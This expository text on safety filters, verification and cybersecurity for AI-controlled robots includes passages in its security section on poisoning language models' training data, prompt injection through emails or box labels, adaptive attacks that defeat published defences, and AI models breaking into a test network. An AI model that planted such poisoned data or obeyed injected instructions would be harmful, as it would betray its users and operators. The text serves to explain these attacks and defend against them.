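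Shielding comes from reinforcement learning, in which some of the learner's trials may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) places the shield either before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it replaces an action only if that action is unsafe. Software constructs the shield from a logical specification and a simplified model of the environment. For example, the model might represent a warehouse floor as a grid of cells, with moves such as "forward", "left" and "wait". The shield would then rule out any move that could lead, however many steps later, to two robots meeting in the same cell. According to the review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the method can provide provable safety while a system learns and after its release.

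A filter based on barrier functions works on continuous quantities such as speed and force. At each moment, it replaces the learned controller's command with the closest permitted one. *VLSA* (2025) applies such a filter to a vision-language-action model's commands for moving and turning the gripper.

The three designs would respond differently if the learned controller mistakenly ordered the robot to speed up when it was half a metre from a person and moving at 1 m/s. A Simplex system would allow the robot to speed up until it reached the edge of the recoverable states, and then brake fully. A shield would delete "forward" from the list of moves. A barrier function with *k* = 1 would turn the order into braking at 1.5 m/s².

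Engineers also have to supply something different for each design. Simplex needs a second controller they can trust, a shield needs a model of the environment with a manageable number of states, and a barrier function needs equations of motion and a suitable *h*. Finding *h* is often the hard part for machines with many joints.

### What Safe-ROS verified

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) put a verified supervisor on a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is widely used software for connecting a robot's programs. Ordinary ROS packages estimate the robot's position, plan a route and issue speed commands. A separate safety program reads the lidar, a laser distance sensor, and sends a stop signal if an obstacle is within 5 cm. Another program, the orchestrator, sits between the route planner and the motors. It passes on the speed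 commands until a stop signal arrives, then replaces them with commands for zero speed.

Benjumea and colleagues wrote the safety program in Gwendolen, a language in which programs store facts as "beliefs". Using a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, they established that whenever the beliefs include "too close", they will eventually include "stopped". They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the orchestrator always responds to a stop request with a zero-speed command and otherwise passes on the planner's command unchanged.

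Both results are narrower than the original requirement that the robot stop immediately. The model checker could not handle explicit time limits, so "immediately" became "eventually". The safety program also adds "stopped" to its beliefs right after sending the stop signal, so the result would hold even if the wheels kept turning. The proof covers a Dafny model of the orchestrator's logic, not the Python program that runs on the robot.

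The rule does not depend on speed. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² can stop within 5 cm only if it is moving at less than about 0.45 m/s, or 0.3 m/s if it takes a tenth of a second to react. A faster robot could obey the rule and still hit the obstacle.

Tests covered some of what the proofs left out. In a laboratory with cones and barrels, Benjumea and colleagues moved obstacles away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time it detected one inside the threshold. In a simulated nuclear waste store, the robot stopped so often that they had to adjust the route planner.

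The paper acknowledges several gaps. The safety program shared a computer and a lidar with the navigation software it was supposed to supervise. The verification ignored perception errors, message delays and uncertainty in the motors, and did not show that the whole robot was safe. The paper also acknowledges that a hardware cut-off could enforce the current rule. The case for a verified program would be stronger for harder tasks, such as guiding the robot back to a door, which the paper leaves to future work.

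### Filters on other physical robots

Nesti and colleagues tested a Simplex design on the same model of robot, in a corridor about two metres wide. They used a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The first virtual machine ran the neural network that steered the robot, and the second read the lidar, monitored distances and controlled the motors. As the robot approached an obstacle, the second virtual machine capped its speed at 1.5 m/s and then at 1 m/s. It stopped the robot in the zone closest to the obstacle, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

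The team chose these limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. They then drove the robot toward a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the system triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle.

They made the zones at the sides smaller because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in the narrow corridor. They considered this acceptable because the network never asked for more than 1 m/s. The robot's protection at the sides therefore relied partly on the network, which the design treats as untrustworthy. When they doubled the network's speed commands, the robot still finished the course, but they report only one run.

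*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports tests of a small delivery robot in ten random arrangements of obstacles. The robot completed all ten with a barrier filter and seven with the best unfiltered planner. The computed margin sometimes dipped slightly below zero, where the mathematical guarantee no longer applies, but an extra buffer around the obstacles prevented collisions. Ten successes are weak evidence, since a robot that failed one run in four would still complete ten in a row about 6% of the time.

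The filter in that experiment was also a learned one, trained on synthetic warehouse data. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) uses a learned filter that works from ordinary camera images. In 180 runs on a wheeled robot, the filter improved the rates of success and collision avoidance, and each calculation took only 9.2 milliseconds. Such filters may well make robots safer, but they put a neural network back into the part that was supposed to be easy to check, so a guarantee would again require proofs about neural networks.

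### What the guarantee assumes

A filter guarantees that the robot cannot cause a particular harm, whatever the learned controller commands, if the sensors are right, the equations of motion describe the robot, a safe state is within reach, no fault elsewhere in the system can disable the filter, and the limit it enforces captures that harm. The logic is sound, but each of these premises fails in some ordinary situation.

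The filter relies on its sensors being right. A 5 cm allowance covers a measurement error of up to 5 cm, but no such allowance covers a person the scanner misses completely. For example, a laser that sweeps a flat plane at ankle height will not detect a hand reaching out from a shelf at chest height. Engineers can add a second kind of sensor and make the filter check that signals keep arriving and have plausible values.

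Designers must then decide what should happen when a check fails. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a system it relies on has failed, because with bad navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot then has no automatic protection. The warehouse robot can stop, which delays its work but is usually safe.

**The motion model must be right.** Oil spilled in the aisle may cut the robot's braking from 2 m/s² to 1 m/s². A robot travelling at 2 m/s that started to respond 1.25 m from a person, the distance given in the table, would then still be moving at about 1.4 m/s when it reached them.

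A model of the surroundings can also be wrong. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) imagines a warehouse robot that trained in the main corridor and later discovers a shortcut. Because the training data contained no forklifts in the shortcut, the robot's model predicts that it is safe. Delgrange argues that shields and similar methods either need an accurate model or complete knowledge of the dynamics, or do not scale to large problems.

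The usual response is to plan for the worst case. A robust barrier function must satisfy its condition for every disturbance within a stated range, such as every braking strength between 1 and 2 m/s². This restores the guarantee if the range is wide enough, but it makes the robot slower. With the allowances in the table, a robot two metres from a person can travel at up to about 2.6 m/s if people always stand still, but only 1.4 m/s if they may walk towards it.

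**A safe state exists.** A safe state is a condition the system can enter after a fault without causing harm. A wheeled robot on a level floor is often safe standing still with its brakes on, though Benjumea and colleagues point out that an inspection robot might stop beside a hazard. Cutting the power to a two-legged robot makes it fall over, possibly onto a person. Even to stand still, it needs working motors, sensors and a balance controller. It could crouch or kneel before the power is cut, but only if those parts keep working long enough.

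*FAITH* (2026) describes a filter for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. After a light push, the robot recovered its balance without hitting the boxes around it. When the filter finds no safe action, it aims for the action predicted to cause the least harm. This is sensible for a robot that is already falling, but it gives no formal guarantee, and the trials on the physical robot did not measure how often it succeeded.

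A car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind. From 30 m/s (108 km/h), it can brake at 6 m/s² and stop in 75 metres, so a filter that checks only the road ahead will allow the stop. The car is then standing in a traffic lane. Suppose a lorry comes round a bend at 25 m/s, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². The lorry needs 100 metres to stop, but its driver may not see the car until it is 80 metres away.

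Designers use fallback manoeuvres, such as steering onto the hard shoulder. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, but Hobbs and colleagues note that it can fly in a safe circle. They also describe filters that simulate the fallback before accepting each new command. If the filter can't find a new safe path, the vehicle follows the last one the filter found. A car with such a filter would overtake only if it could still reach the shoulder afterwards.

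These fallbacks remove much of the simplicity that made the filter attractive. To reach the shoulder, a car needs steering, a view of the adjacent lanes and several seconds of working electronics, and engineers have to verify all of it. If the car may stop only on the shoulder, the filter would also have to keep it off any long bridge without a shoulder.

The filter must be independent of the learned controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle. The guarantee no longer holds if an operating system fault crashes either of them. A shared sensor is also a weakness, because glare on a camera can blind both the learned controller and a filter that uses the same images.

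Separate computers and sensors are the most direct remedy, but they add weight, cost and power consumption. Nesti and colleagues' hypervisor avoids the need for a second computer, but they found that dividing the ports, processors and memory between the two sides made design and testing considerably harder. On the pendulum, the slowest exchange with the neural network took 3.98 of the permitted 4 milliseconds.

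A simpler protection is a brake that engages automatically when the filter's signal stops. This suits the warehouse robot well but would be dangerous on the fast road. The need for independence is therefore hardest to meet in machines that cannot stop safely.

**The limit captures the harm.** The margin *h* measures the distance between the robot and a person along the floor, so it doesn't account for a heavy box held above someone's head or stop the robot from parking in front of a fire exit. The filter in *VLSA* represents the gripper and the obstacles as ellipsoids, but a limit that covers only the gripper would let the arm's elbow hit somebody. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) extends the protection to several parts of the arm. A distance limit can't capture hazards that depend on meaning, such as the blueberry.

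The same problem arises with software that doesn't control a robot. A filter on an office agent might block every payment above €500 but let through ten payments of €499 to the same fraudster. A limit on the daily total would fix this case, and engineers can add more limits as they discover new harms, but the proof covers only the limits they have written down.

### What caution costs

Margins for all these uncertainties make a robot slower and stop it more often. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the unconditional guarantees of classic shields often too conservative, and instead uses shields that allow a set level of risk. This can be reasonable for a robot that might scratch a shelf, but if a robot might crush a hand, somebody has to decide what level of risk is acceptable, because the shield doesn't determine it.

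A filter that makes the smallest safe correction at each step can also leave the robot stuck. Suppose a pallet blocks the robot's path and the learned controller keeps sending the command "forward". At each step, the filter chooses the safe command closest to "forward", so the robot stays beside the pallet instead of going round it. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the safety limit strict but makes the filter favour commands that lead around the obstacle and back to the task. In the real-arm test in *LIBERO-Safety*, a filter that corrected several planned movements together steered the gripper round a bottle. Without the filter, the arm knocked the bottle over.

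Even a successful correction may leave the robot in a position its training didn't cover. If all the demonstrations showed a straight reach for a cup, the learned controller may perform badly after the filter pushes the arm to one side. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by collecting more varied demonstrations, including examples of finishing the task from unusual positions.

Limiting a controller does not always reduce its performance much. In tests of the multi-link filter around moving hazards, the share of runs with a collision fell from 65.62% to 27.27%, with no statistically clear change in how often the robot completed its task. The remaining collisions are a bigger concern than the lost performance. Even under a stricter count that included only recorded contacts, collisions occurred in 13.17% of runs with the filter.

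People's patience also limits how cautious a filter can be. One pilot told psychologists studying Auto GCAS that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they could wait no longer. Based on these flights, the developers decided that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a recovery in time. They also gave pilots an off switch, and ranked avoiding interference with the pilot above preventing collisions.

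## Security by design: building for deliberate attack

An automatic pull-up protects an F-16 if the pilot faints, but not if someone who wants the aircraft to crash can reach the off switch. Security by design addresses such deliberate attacks, which invalidate much of the arithmetic behind a safety claim.

Accidental faults happen with some frequency. Suppose the warehouse robot has two sensors that detect people, and each misses one person in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person once in 100 million approaches. In a fleet of 500 robots with twenty approaches each per day, this would happen about once in 10,000 working days. An attacker looks for the conditions in which both sensors fail and then creates them, and the one-in-100-million figure doesn't measure how hard that is.

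The two sensors also can't be assumed to fail independently, because an intruder in the robot's computer may be able to switch off both at once. Brakes wear out on one robot at a time, but all 500 robots run the same software and share its flaws.

Insurers use past claims to estimate how often attacks happen. These estimates are useful while attackers' methods and costs stay roughly the same, but they can become useless within weeks if someone finds a new flaw or releases a better tool. Estimates of brake wear don't have this problem, because brakes don't wear out faster when people learn more about them.

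### Who might attack the warehouse robot

Security engineers have no failure rate to add up, so they start from a threat model, a structured account of who might attack a product, what they want, how they could reach it and what harm would follow. It does for attackers roughly what a risk assessment does for hazards.

The robot's manufacturer would first list what needs protecting, such as the stop function, the parameters of the learned models and the camera footage of staff. Attackers might include criminals who want a ransom, a dismissed technician who still has a password, and a teenager with a laptop in the car park. They could try the wireless link, the update server, the maintenance socket or a supplier's software. They could also use the sensors, because anything the camera sees is outside input, including the print on the boxes.

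The manufacturer then marks each point where data passes from something it doesn't control to something it does, and considers the worst that data could do. For example, the warehouse's order system sends the robot its destinations. If an intruder takes over the order system but the stop works regardless of the orders, the intruder can disrupt the robot's work but cannot drive it into anyone. If the order system can also change the stop's settings, the manufacturer has found a serious design fault while it is still easy to correct.

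A threat model can have gaps, just as the robot's specification left out children. A checker can open the casing, count the sockets and radios, and see whether the model covers them all, but nobody can show that it covers every attack someone might think of. This is a good reason to prefer designs that limit what any attacker can do, however clever.

### Principles and how to check them

The table applies six common principles to the warehouse robot.

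| Principle | In the warehouse robot | What a checker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: each part has only the access it needs | The order system can send destinations but cannot change speed limits | Send other commands from the order system's account and confirm that the robot refuses them |
| Secure defaults: the product is secure before the customer changes anything | Each robot has its own password, and remote access is off | Unpack several robots and read their settings |
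| Small attack surface: there are few ways in | No radio or network service that the job doesn't need | Compare the robot's actual connections with the threat model |
| Signed updates: the product installs only software that its maker has approved | The robot checks a digital signature before it installs anything | Offer it altered, unsigned and outdated updates |
| Memory-safe languages: they stop a program from using memory it shouldn't | Programmers write the wireless and update software in such a language | Measure how much of the code that handles outside data still uses older languages |
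| Separation of trusted instructions from untrusted data | Text on a box can supply an address but never a command | Trace where the text can go inside the software |

Most of these checks give a clear answer, and some of the answers hold against attackers of any skill, since nobody can misuse a radio that the robot doesn't have. Other checks, such as verifying the digital signature on an update, prove less than they seem to. The manufacturer signs the update with a secret key, and the robot uses a matching public key to detect any later change. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved the update, but the update may still be faulty, or someone may have stolen the key. A checker therefore also needs to know who at the manufacturer can use the key.

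Android provides some of the best evidence that memory-safe languages improve security on a large scale. Google began writing much of Android's new code in these languages and left most of the old code as it was. In 2024 it reported that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, and in 2025 that they had fallen below 20%. The yearly number of these flaws also fell, from more than 220 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, so their share did not fall merely because other flaws became more common.

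This was not a controlled experiment, and Google improved other protections over the same years. Still, the drop is large, and Google achieved it without rewriting all its old code, which is encouraging for robot makers. But a memory-safe language won't fix a weak password or a badly designed encryption scheme.

### What auditors found in commercial robots

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports a security audit of the Unitree G1, a robot already on sale. The auditors took the robot apart, examined its files and programs, and monitored its network traffic. They found sophisticated protections, including two layers of encryption, but also critical vulnerabilities. They concluded that an intruder could use the robot to carry data out of a building or as a base for attacking other systems.

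The encryption itself had fundamental weaknesses, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a shorter account of the same work by the firm Alias Robotics and two independent researchers. It cites Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that an encryption scheme should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. The audit also found that the robot's Bluetooth set-up had flaws and that the robot persistently sent out data.

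The robot would have passed a checklist that only covered whether it encrypts its data. The auditors found the weakness by studying how the encryption worked, which takes far more skill and time than completing a checklist.

The audit covered one model from one manufacturer. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, compared several humanoid platforms by setting 39 known attacks against 35 defences and weighting the results by risk. The platforms' security maturity scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. Such scores can help a manufacturer decide where to spend money, but they depend on the chosen weights, and a robot that scores 79.5% may still have a vulnerability that is enough on its own for an attack to succeed.

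Neglect is common outside robotics too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit longstanding weaknesses.

### Weaknesses of learned components

A learned model can have all the flaws of ordinary software and some of its own. For example, its training data can be poisoned, meaning that somebody has planted examples to make the model misbehave in circumstances they choose. The model behaves normally the rest of the time, so ordinary tests will probably miss the problem. Sinha and colleagues point out that robot makers often build on large models trained on internet data and may know little about what that data contained.

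An attacker can poison a model even when most of its training data is clean. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes planting a harmless test behaviour in language models of several sizes. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for each model, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much data as the smallest. The percentage of clean data is therefore a poor measure of protection. A manufacturer can record the origin of each batch of training data and review what customers' robots send back before training on it. It can also prevent the model from accessing the robot's stop function, which limits the damage a poisoned model can do.

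An attacker can also mislead a trained model by altering its inputs. Sinha and colleagues warn that many robot models are too large to run on the robot, so the robot depends on a connection to a data centre. An attacker who compromised this connection could send movement commands or remove a warning sign from the camera images. Running the model on the robot avoids this exposure.

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model processes. An office agent, for example, receives its owner's request and the text of an incoming email as one stream of words, so it may treat a sentence in the email as an order. Ordinary programs can keep commands and data separate, but a language model has no reliable internal boundary between them.

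Developers have tried to train models to ignore such instructions or to screen them out. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapting their attacks to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had largely measured how often a fixed set of attacks worked, as one would measure a fault, which does not adapt to the defence.

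*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for carrying it out. A second model reads the untrusted content but cannot take actions, and can only return values such as a date or an address. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and uses this to check every action against a written policy before taking it. A policy might forbid sending a confidential file to an address that came from an email.

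On a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with a provable guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. The guarantee covers only what the policies cover, and somebody has to write those policies. CaMeL also cannot correct false content, so if an invoice lists the wrong amount, the agent may pay it. Some tasks, such as "do what this email asks", require the content to determine the actions, which the design prevents.

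The warehouse robot could use a simpler version. Suppose a language model reads the label on each box, but the software rejects any output from it that isn't one of forty loading-bay numbers. Someone who printed a malicious label could send a box to the wrong bay but couldn't make the robot do anything else. An engineer can confirm this limit by reading a few lines of conventional code, without knowing how the model works.

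### The duties in European law

Section 1.1.9 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation covers protection against corruption, meaning tampering with or damage to software and data. Connecting another device to the robot, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data critical to meeting the safety requirements and protect them adequately against accidental and intentional corruption. The robot must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not.

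Under section 1.2.1, the control system must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation", where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. It must allow a log of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. After an accident, an inspector could therefore find out which version was running. The duty to withstand attacks covers only those that lead to a hazard, so it doesn't cover an intruder who merely copies camera footage. It is unclear whether an employee counts as a third party.

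The Cyber Resilience Act is broader, and would still be relevant if someone stole footage from the robot without creating any physical danger. Its essential requirements depend partly on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, and include secure default settings, protection from unauthorised access, a limited attack surface and the ability to receive security updates. A manufacturer may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must keep a list of its software components and deal with new vulnerabilities without delay.

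Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against attacks on learned components, including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. Jugel, an official of the Commission's AI Office, concludes in the presentation *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity* that a high-risk system that isn't cybersecure is "by definition, not safe" under the Act.

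Article 15(5) of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to the warehouse robot, because lawmakers have moved machinery out of the Act's direct regime, but the Cyber Resilience Act will apply. Article 15(5) does apply directly to medical software that reads scans, while the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

ETSI, a European standards body, offers more practical detail in its baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223. Its thirteen principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. For instance, developers should give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. The standard is voluntary, though a company could use it to show that it had taken AI security seriously.

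### Which attacks are now foreseeable

None of these texts specifies how capable an attacker manufacturers must plan for. The Machinery Regulation comes closest with the phrase "reasonably foreseeable", but what a reasonable manufacturer would foresee has changed quickly.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a test on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing how well AI models can attack. The institute spent five months building the range and, unlike in earlier ones, left no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve attempts without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all eleven runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*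 that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence that the model usually succeeds on this particular network. A model with a success rate below 78% would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. In April 2026, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete an easier range, did so in only three of ten attempts.

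Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking in the public version. No security team was watching the network or responding. A setup error gave the models more internal access than intended, although they had no login details. The network was also smaller than most companies', with no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

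Other evidence also suggests caution. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the hardest in its tests on real software and hardware. In September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been releasing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. That summer, several companies' models reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

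The setup error is probably the weakest reason for a robot manufacturer to dismiss an AI attacker with its safeguards removed as still a laboratory curiosity. The error put the models in roughly the position of an intruder who already has a foothold inside the network. The manufacturer most needs to consider that case, because the warehouse robot shares its customer's network with office computers and the order system, and the manufacturer controls none of them. The lack of a security team is also realistic for many warehouses overnight.

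The safeguards may not remain an obstacle either. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's supervision. In 2025, AISI measured these models as six to ten months behind the best ones on cyber tasks. It later found a smaller gap, though it warned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps. A robot that goes on sale in 2027 may work for ten years. Since a government institute published this result, it would be hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen that a skilled attack from inside the building might become cheap during that time.

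The institute did not test a robot, and breaking into a company's computers is different from making a machine hurt someone. A robot maker can keep the two separate by giving the laser scanner, the safety controller and the brakes no connection that could carry a command from the network. Even an intruder who controls the whole network then can't disable the safety stop. A checker can confirm this by tracing the wires, and the result doesn't depend on how capable next year's models are, whereas a claim about an attacker's skill can be out of date before the first robot is delivered.

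### The emergency stop and the password

Security engineers normally want a machine to authenticate people, or check who they are, before obeying them. But safety engineers want even a visitor without a badge to be able to stop the robot if they see a trapped hand. The Machinery Regulation supports the safety engineers' view by requiring the emergency stop to be quickly accessible and to work at all times, whatever mode the machine is in.

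This openness is acceptable because stopping the warehouse robot does little harm, since a vandal who presses the button only delays some boxes. Restarting the robot is more dangerous. Under the Regulation, releasing the button must not restart the machine, and the manufacturer may restrict certain functions to certain categories of operator. The manufacturer can therefore use badge authentication to limit restarting to trained staff, while anyone can still stop the robot.

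A stop command sent over the network needs different treatment from the stop button on each robot. A vandal in the aisle can stop one robot at a time, but if the network command is open to anyone, someone in another country could stop all 500. If the command requires a password, a supervisor who has forgotten it may be unable to stop the fleet in an emergency. The manufacturer can leave the buttons open to everyone and require authentication only for the remote command. It can also make the robots stop whenever they lose an authenticated signal from the control room, so that nobody needs to send a stop command. Anyone who jams the signal will then stop the fleet, which is expensive but safe.

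The compromise works only if stopping is safe. If a driverless car stopped dead whenever it lost its signal, an attacker could cause a crash on a fast road by blocking the signal. Passengers could instead have an open button that makes the car pull onto the shoulder, which it would have to do without the signal. A hospital robot carrying blood to an operating theatre is harder to classify, because stopping it protects people in the corridor but may endanger the patient. Its designers could add a compartment that staff can open by hand, so a nurse can carry the blood the rest of the way.

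### Patching before the tests are finished

Safety engineers prefer to leave a verified system alone because any change may invalidate the evidence used to verify it, while security engineers want to change it as soon as they learn of a flaw. When the AI Security Institute published its cyber-range results on 1 December 2026, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

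A security patch can work as intended and still make a robot's safety margin wrong. Suppose a patch encrypts the messages between the robot's scanner and its brakes, and the extra computation delays each stop by 50 milliseconds. If the robot is moving at 2 m/s towards a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the gap between them closes by another 18 cm before the brakes engage.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how hurried patching can disrupt ordinary computers. On 17 November 2026, an internal network at the US National Security Agency went offline during maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patches for PHP, a programming language in which AI had helped to find widespread vulnerabilities, and said that some systems did "not come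 back up". The report also covered outages that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration, but the government and the companies said there was no evidence that these were linked or that attackers had caused them.

Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly twenty times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). A robot maker that needed six weeks to test each patch could not keep up with even a small fraction of that number.

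How long to test a patch depends on the risk that it contains a dangerous fault and the risk that someone attacks the unpatched robots in the meantime. Suppose a new patch has a 4% chance of containing a dangerous fault, and each week of testing halves the remaining risk. The first week then removes two percentage points of risk, the second removes one, the third half a point and the fourth a quarter. If the chance of a harmful attack on the unpatched robots is 0.3% a week, and the two harms are equally bad, it is worth testing for three weeks. If the chance of attack is 3% a week, even the first week of testing adds more risk than it removes, and the manufacturer should release the patch immediately. If attacks become cheaper, and so more likely, there is less time for verification. In practice nobody knows the weekly chance of attack, and people can honestly disagree about it by a factor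 of ten.

Manufacturers often update a few machines first and watch them. This would catch a robot that fails to restart, but some faults take longer to appear. Microsoft traced its November outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer. A gradual release also leaves most of the fleet exposed after the patch is public. Grantham-Philips and colleagues noted Google's report that attackers use AI to study patches and identify the flaws they correct. Rolling back a bad patch restores the original flaw.

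Taking the robots off the network while the tests run would often be better. The warehouse robot could work slowly from a list of orders loaded by hand, and remote attackers couldn't reach it. The manufacturer has to plan for this, because a robot that needs a data centre to recognise a box can't work offline.

The most useful measure is to run the stop on its own controller, which shares nothing with the network software. Engineers make this choice much earlier, when they decide how to divide up the software. The manufacturer can then patch the network software within hours without invalidating the evidence that the stop works. It would still have to show that the patch cannot affect the controller, but that is much less work than retesting the whole robot. The Cyber Resilience Act encourages similar separation by requiring manufacturers to provide security updates separately from new features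 where this is technically feasible. According to its recitals, automatic updates are not expected at industrial sites, where they can disrupt operations.

Dividing up the software doesn't help when the flaw is inside the learned model. Retraining the model to correct one mistake may cause others, as with the pictures of crouching workers, so the retrained model needs nearly as much testing as a new one. Attackers may already know about the flaw, but until the tests are finished, the manufacturer can only restrict what the model controls, for example by lowering the robot's top speed or handing some of the model's decisions to a person.

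## Specifications and proofs: what can be shown mathematically

A manufacturer could release a retrained model much sooner if it could prove the new version safe instead of testing it for weeks. A proof is also the strongest meaning anyone could give to the Commission's word "verifiably". Testers can try a million camera images, but a proof also covers images that nobody has tried. For a learned model *f*, it usually establishes a statement of this form:

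for every input *x* in a set *X*, the output *f*(*x*) lies in a set *Y*.

The specification consists of *X*, the set of situations the claim covers, and *Y*, the set of outputs the engineers will accept. Shrinking *X* or enlarging *Y* makes the proof easier but the result less useful.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a tiny network sets the warehouse robot's speed. Its input *x* is the distance to the nearest obstacle, from 0 to 2 metres, and its output *y* is a speed in metres per second:

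*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Large networks contain thousands or millions of these units. The engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5 m/s.

The simplest method, interval bounds, follows a range of values through the network one operation at a time. If *x* is between 0 and 2, then ReLU(*x*) is between 0 and 2, and ReLU(*x* − 1) is between 0 and 1. Their difference, *y*, is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. The speed does stay within that range, but the range is too wide to prove the limit because the method treats the two terms as independent. For *y* to reach 2, *x* would have to be 2 in one term and no more than 1 in the other.

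It helps to split the range at *x* = 1, where the second ReLU switches on. Below 1, the second term is zero, so *y* = *x*, which lies between 0 and 1. Above 1, both terms are linear, so *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. To find this, the method must track how each term depends on *x*, because intervals alone still give an upper bound of 2. The true range is therefore 0 to 1, which proves that *y* stays at least 0.5 m/s below the limit.

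If the engineers had wanted a limit of 0.9 m/s, the search would have found a counterexample, such as *x* = 1.5, where *y* = 1. On a larger network, the search may run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample. Every ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of cases, so thirty of them can produce more than a billion.

Good linear bounds avoid many of these splits. ReLU(*x* − 1) is never less than *x* − 1, so *y* is at most *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1 over the whole range, without a split. In a large network nobody can pick the right line by eye, so software starts with a rough one and adjusts its slope to tighten the bound.

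### What verifiers can handle

The tools that do this on real networks compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen of them did on a main set of 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, works much like the hand calculation. It computes linear bounds for the whole range and tightens them. If the bounds are still too loose for a proof, it splits the problem and repeats the calculation on each part. It settled 3,164 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

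Splitting accounts for much of that. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant that calculates linear bounds but never splits, proved 544 properties. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, although its developers had an AI model write it in two months.

The table shows the range of problems in the competition.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Property to prove |
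|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a simulated drone stable | 275 | 6 | The drone's state moves towards a stable one |
| Safety margins for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The margin holds in every state within set bounds |
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | The advice obeys a rule over a range of flight states |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if every colour value shifts by up to 1/255 |
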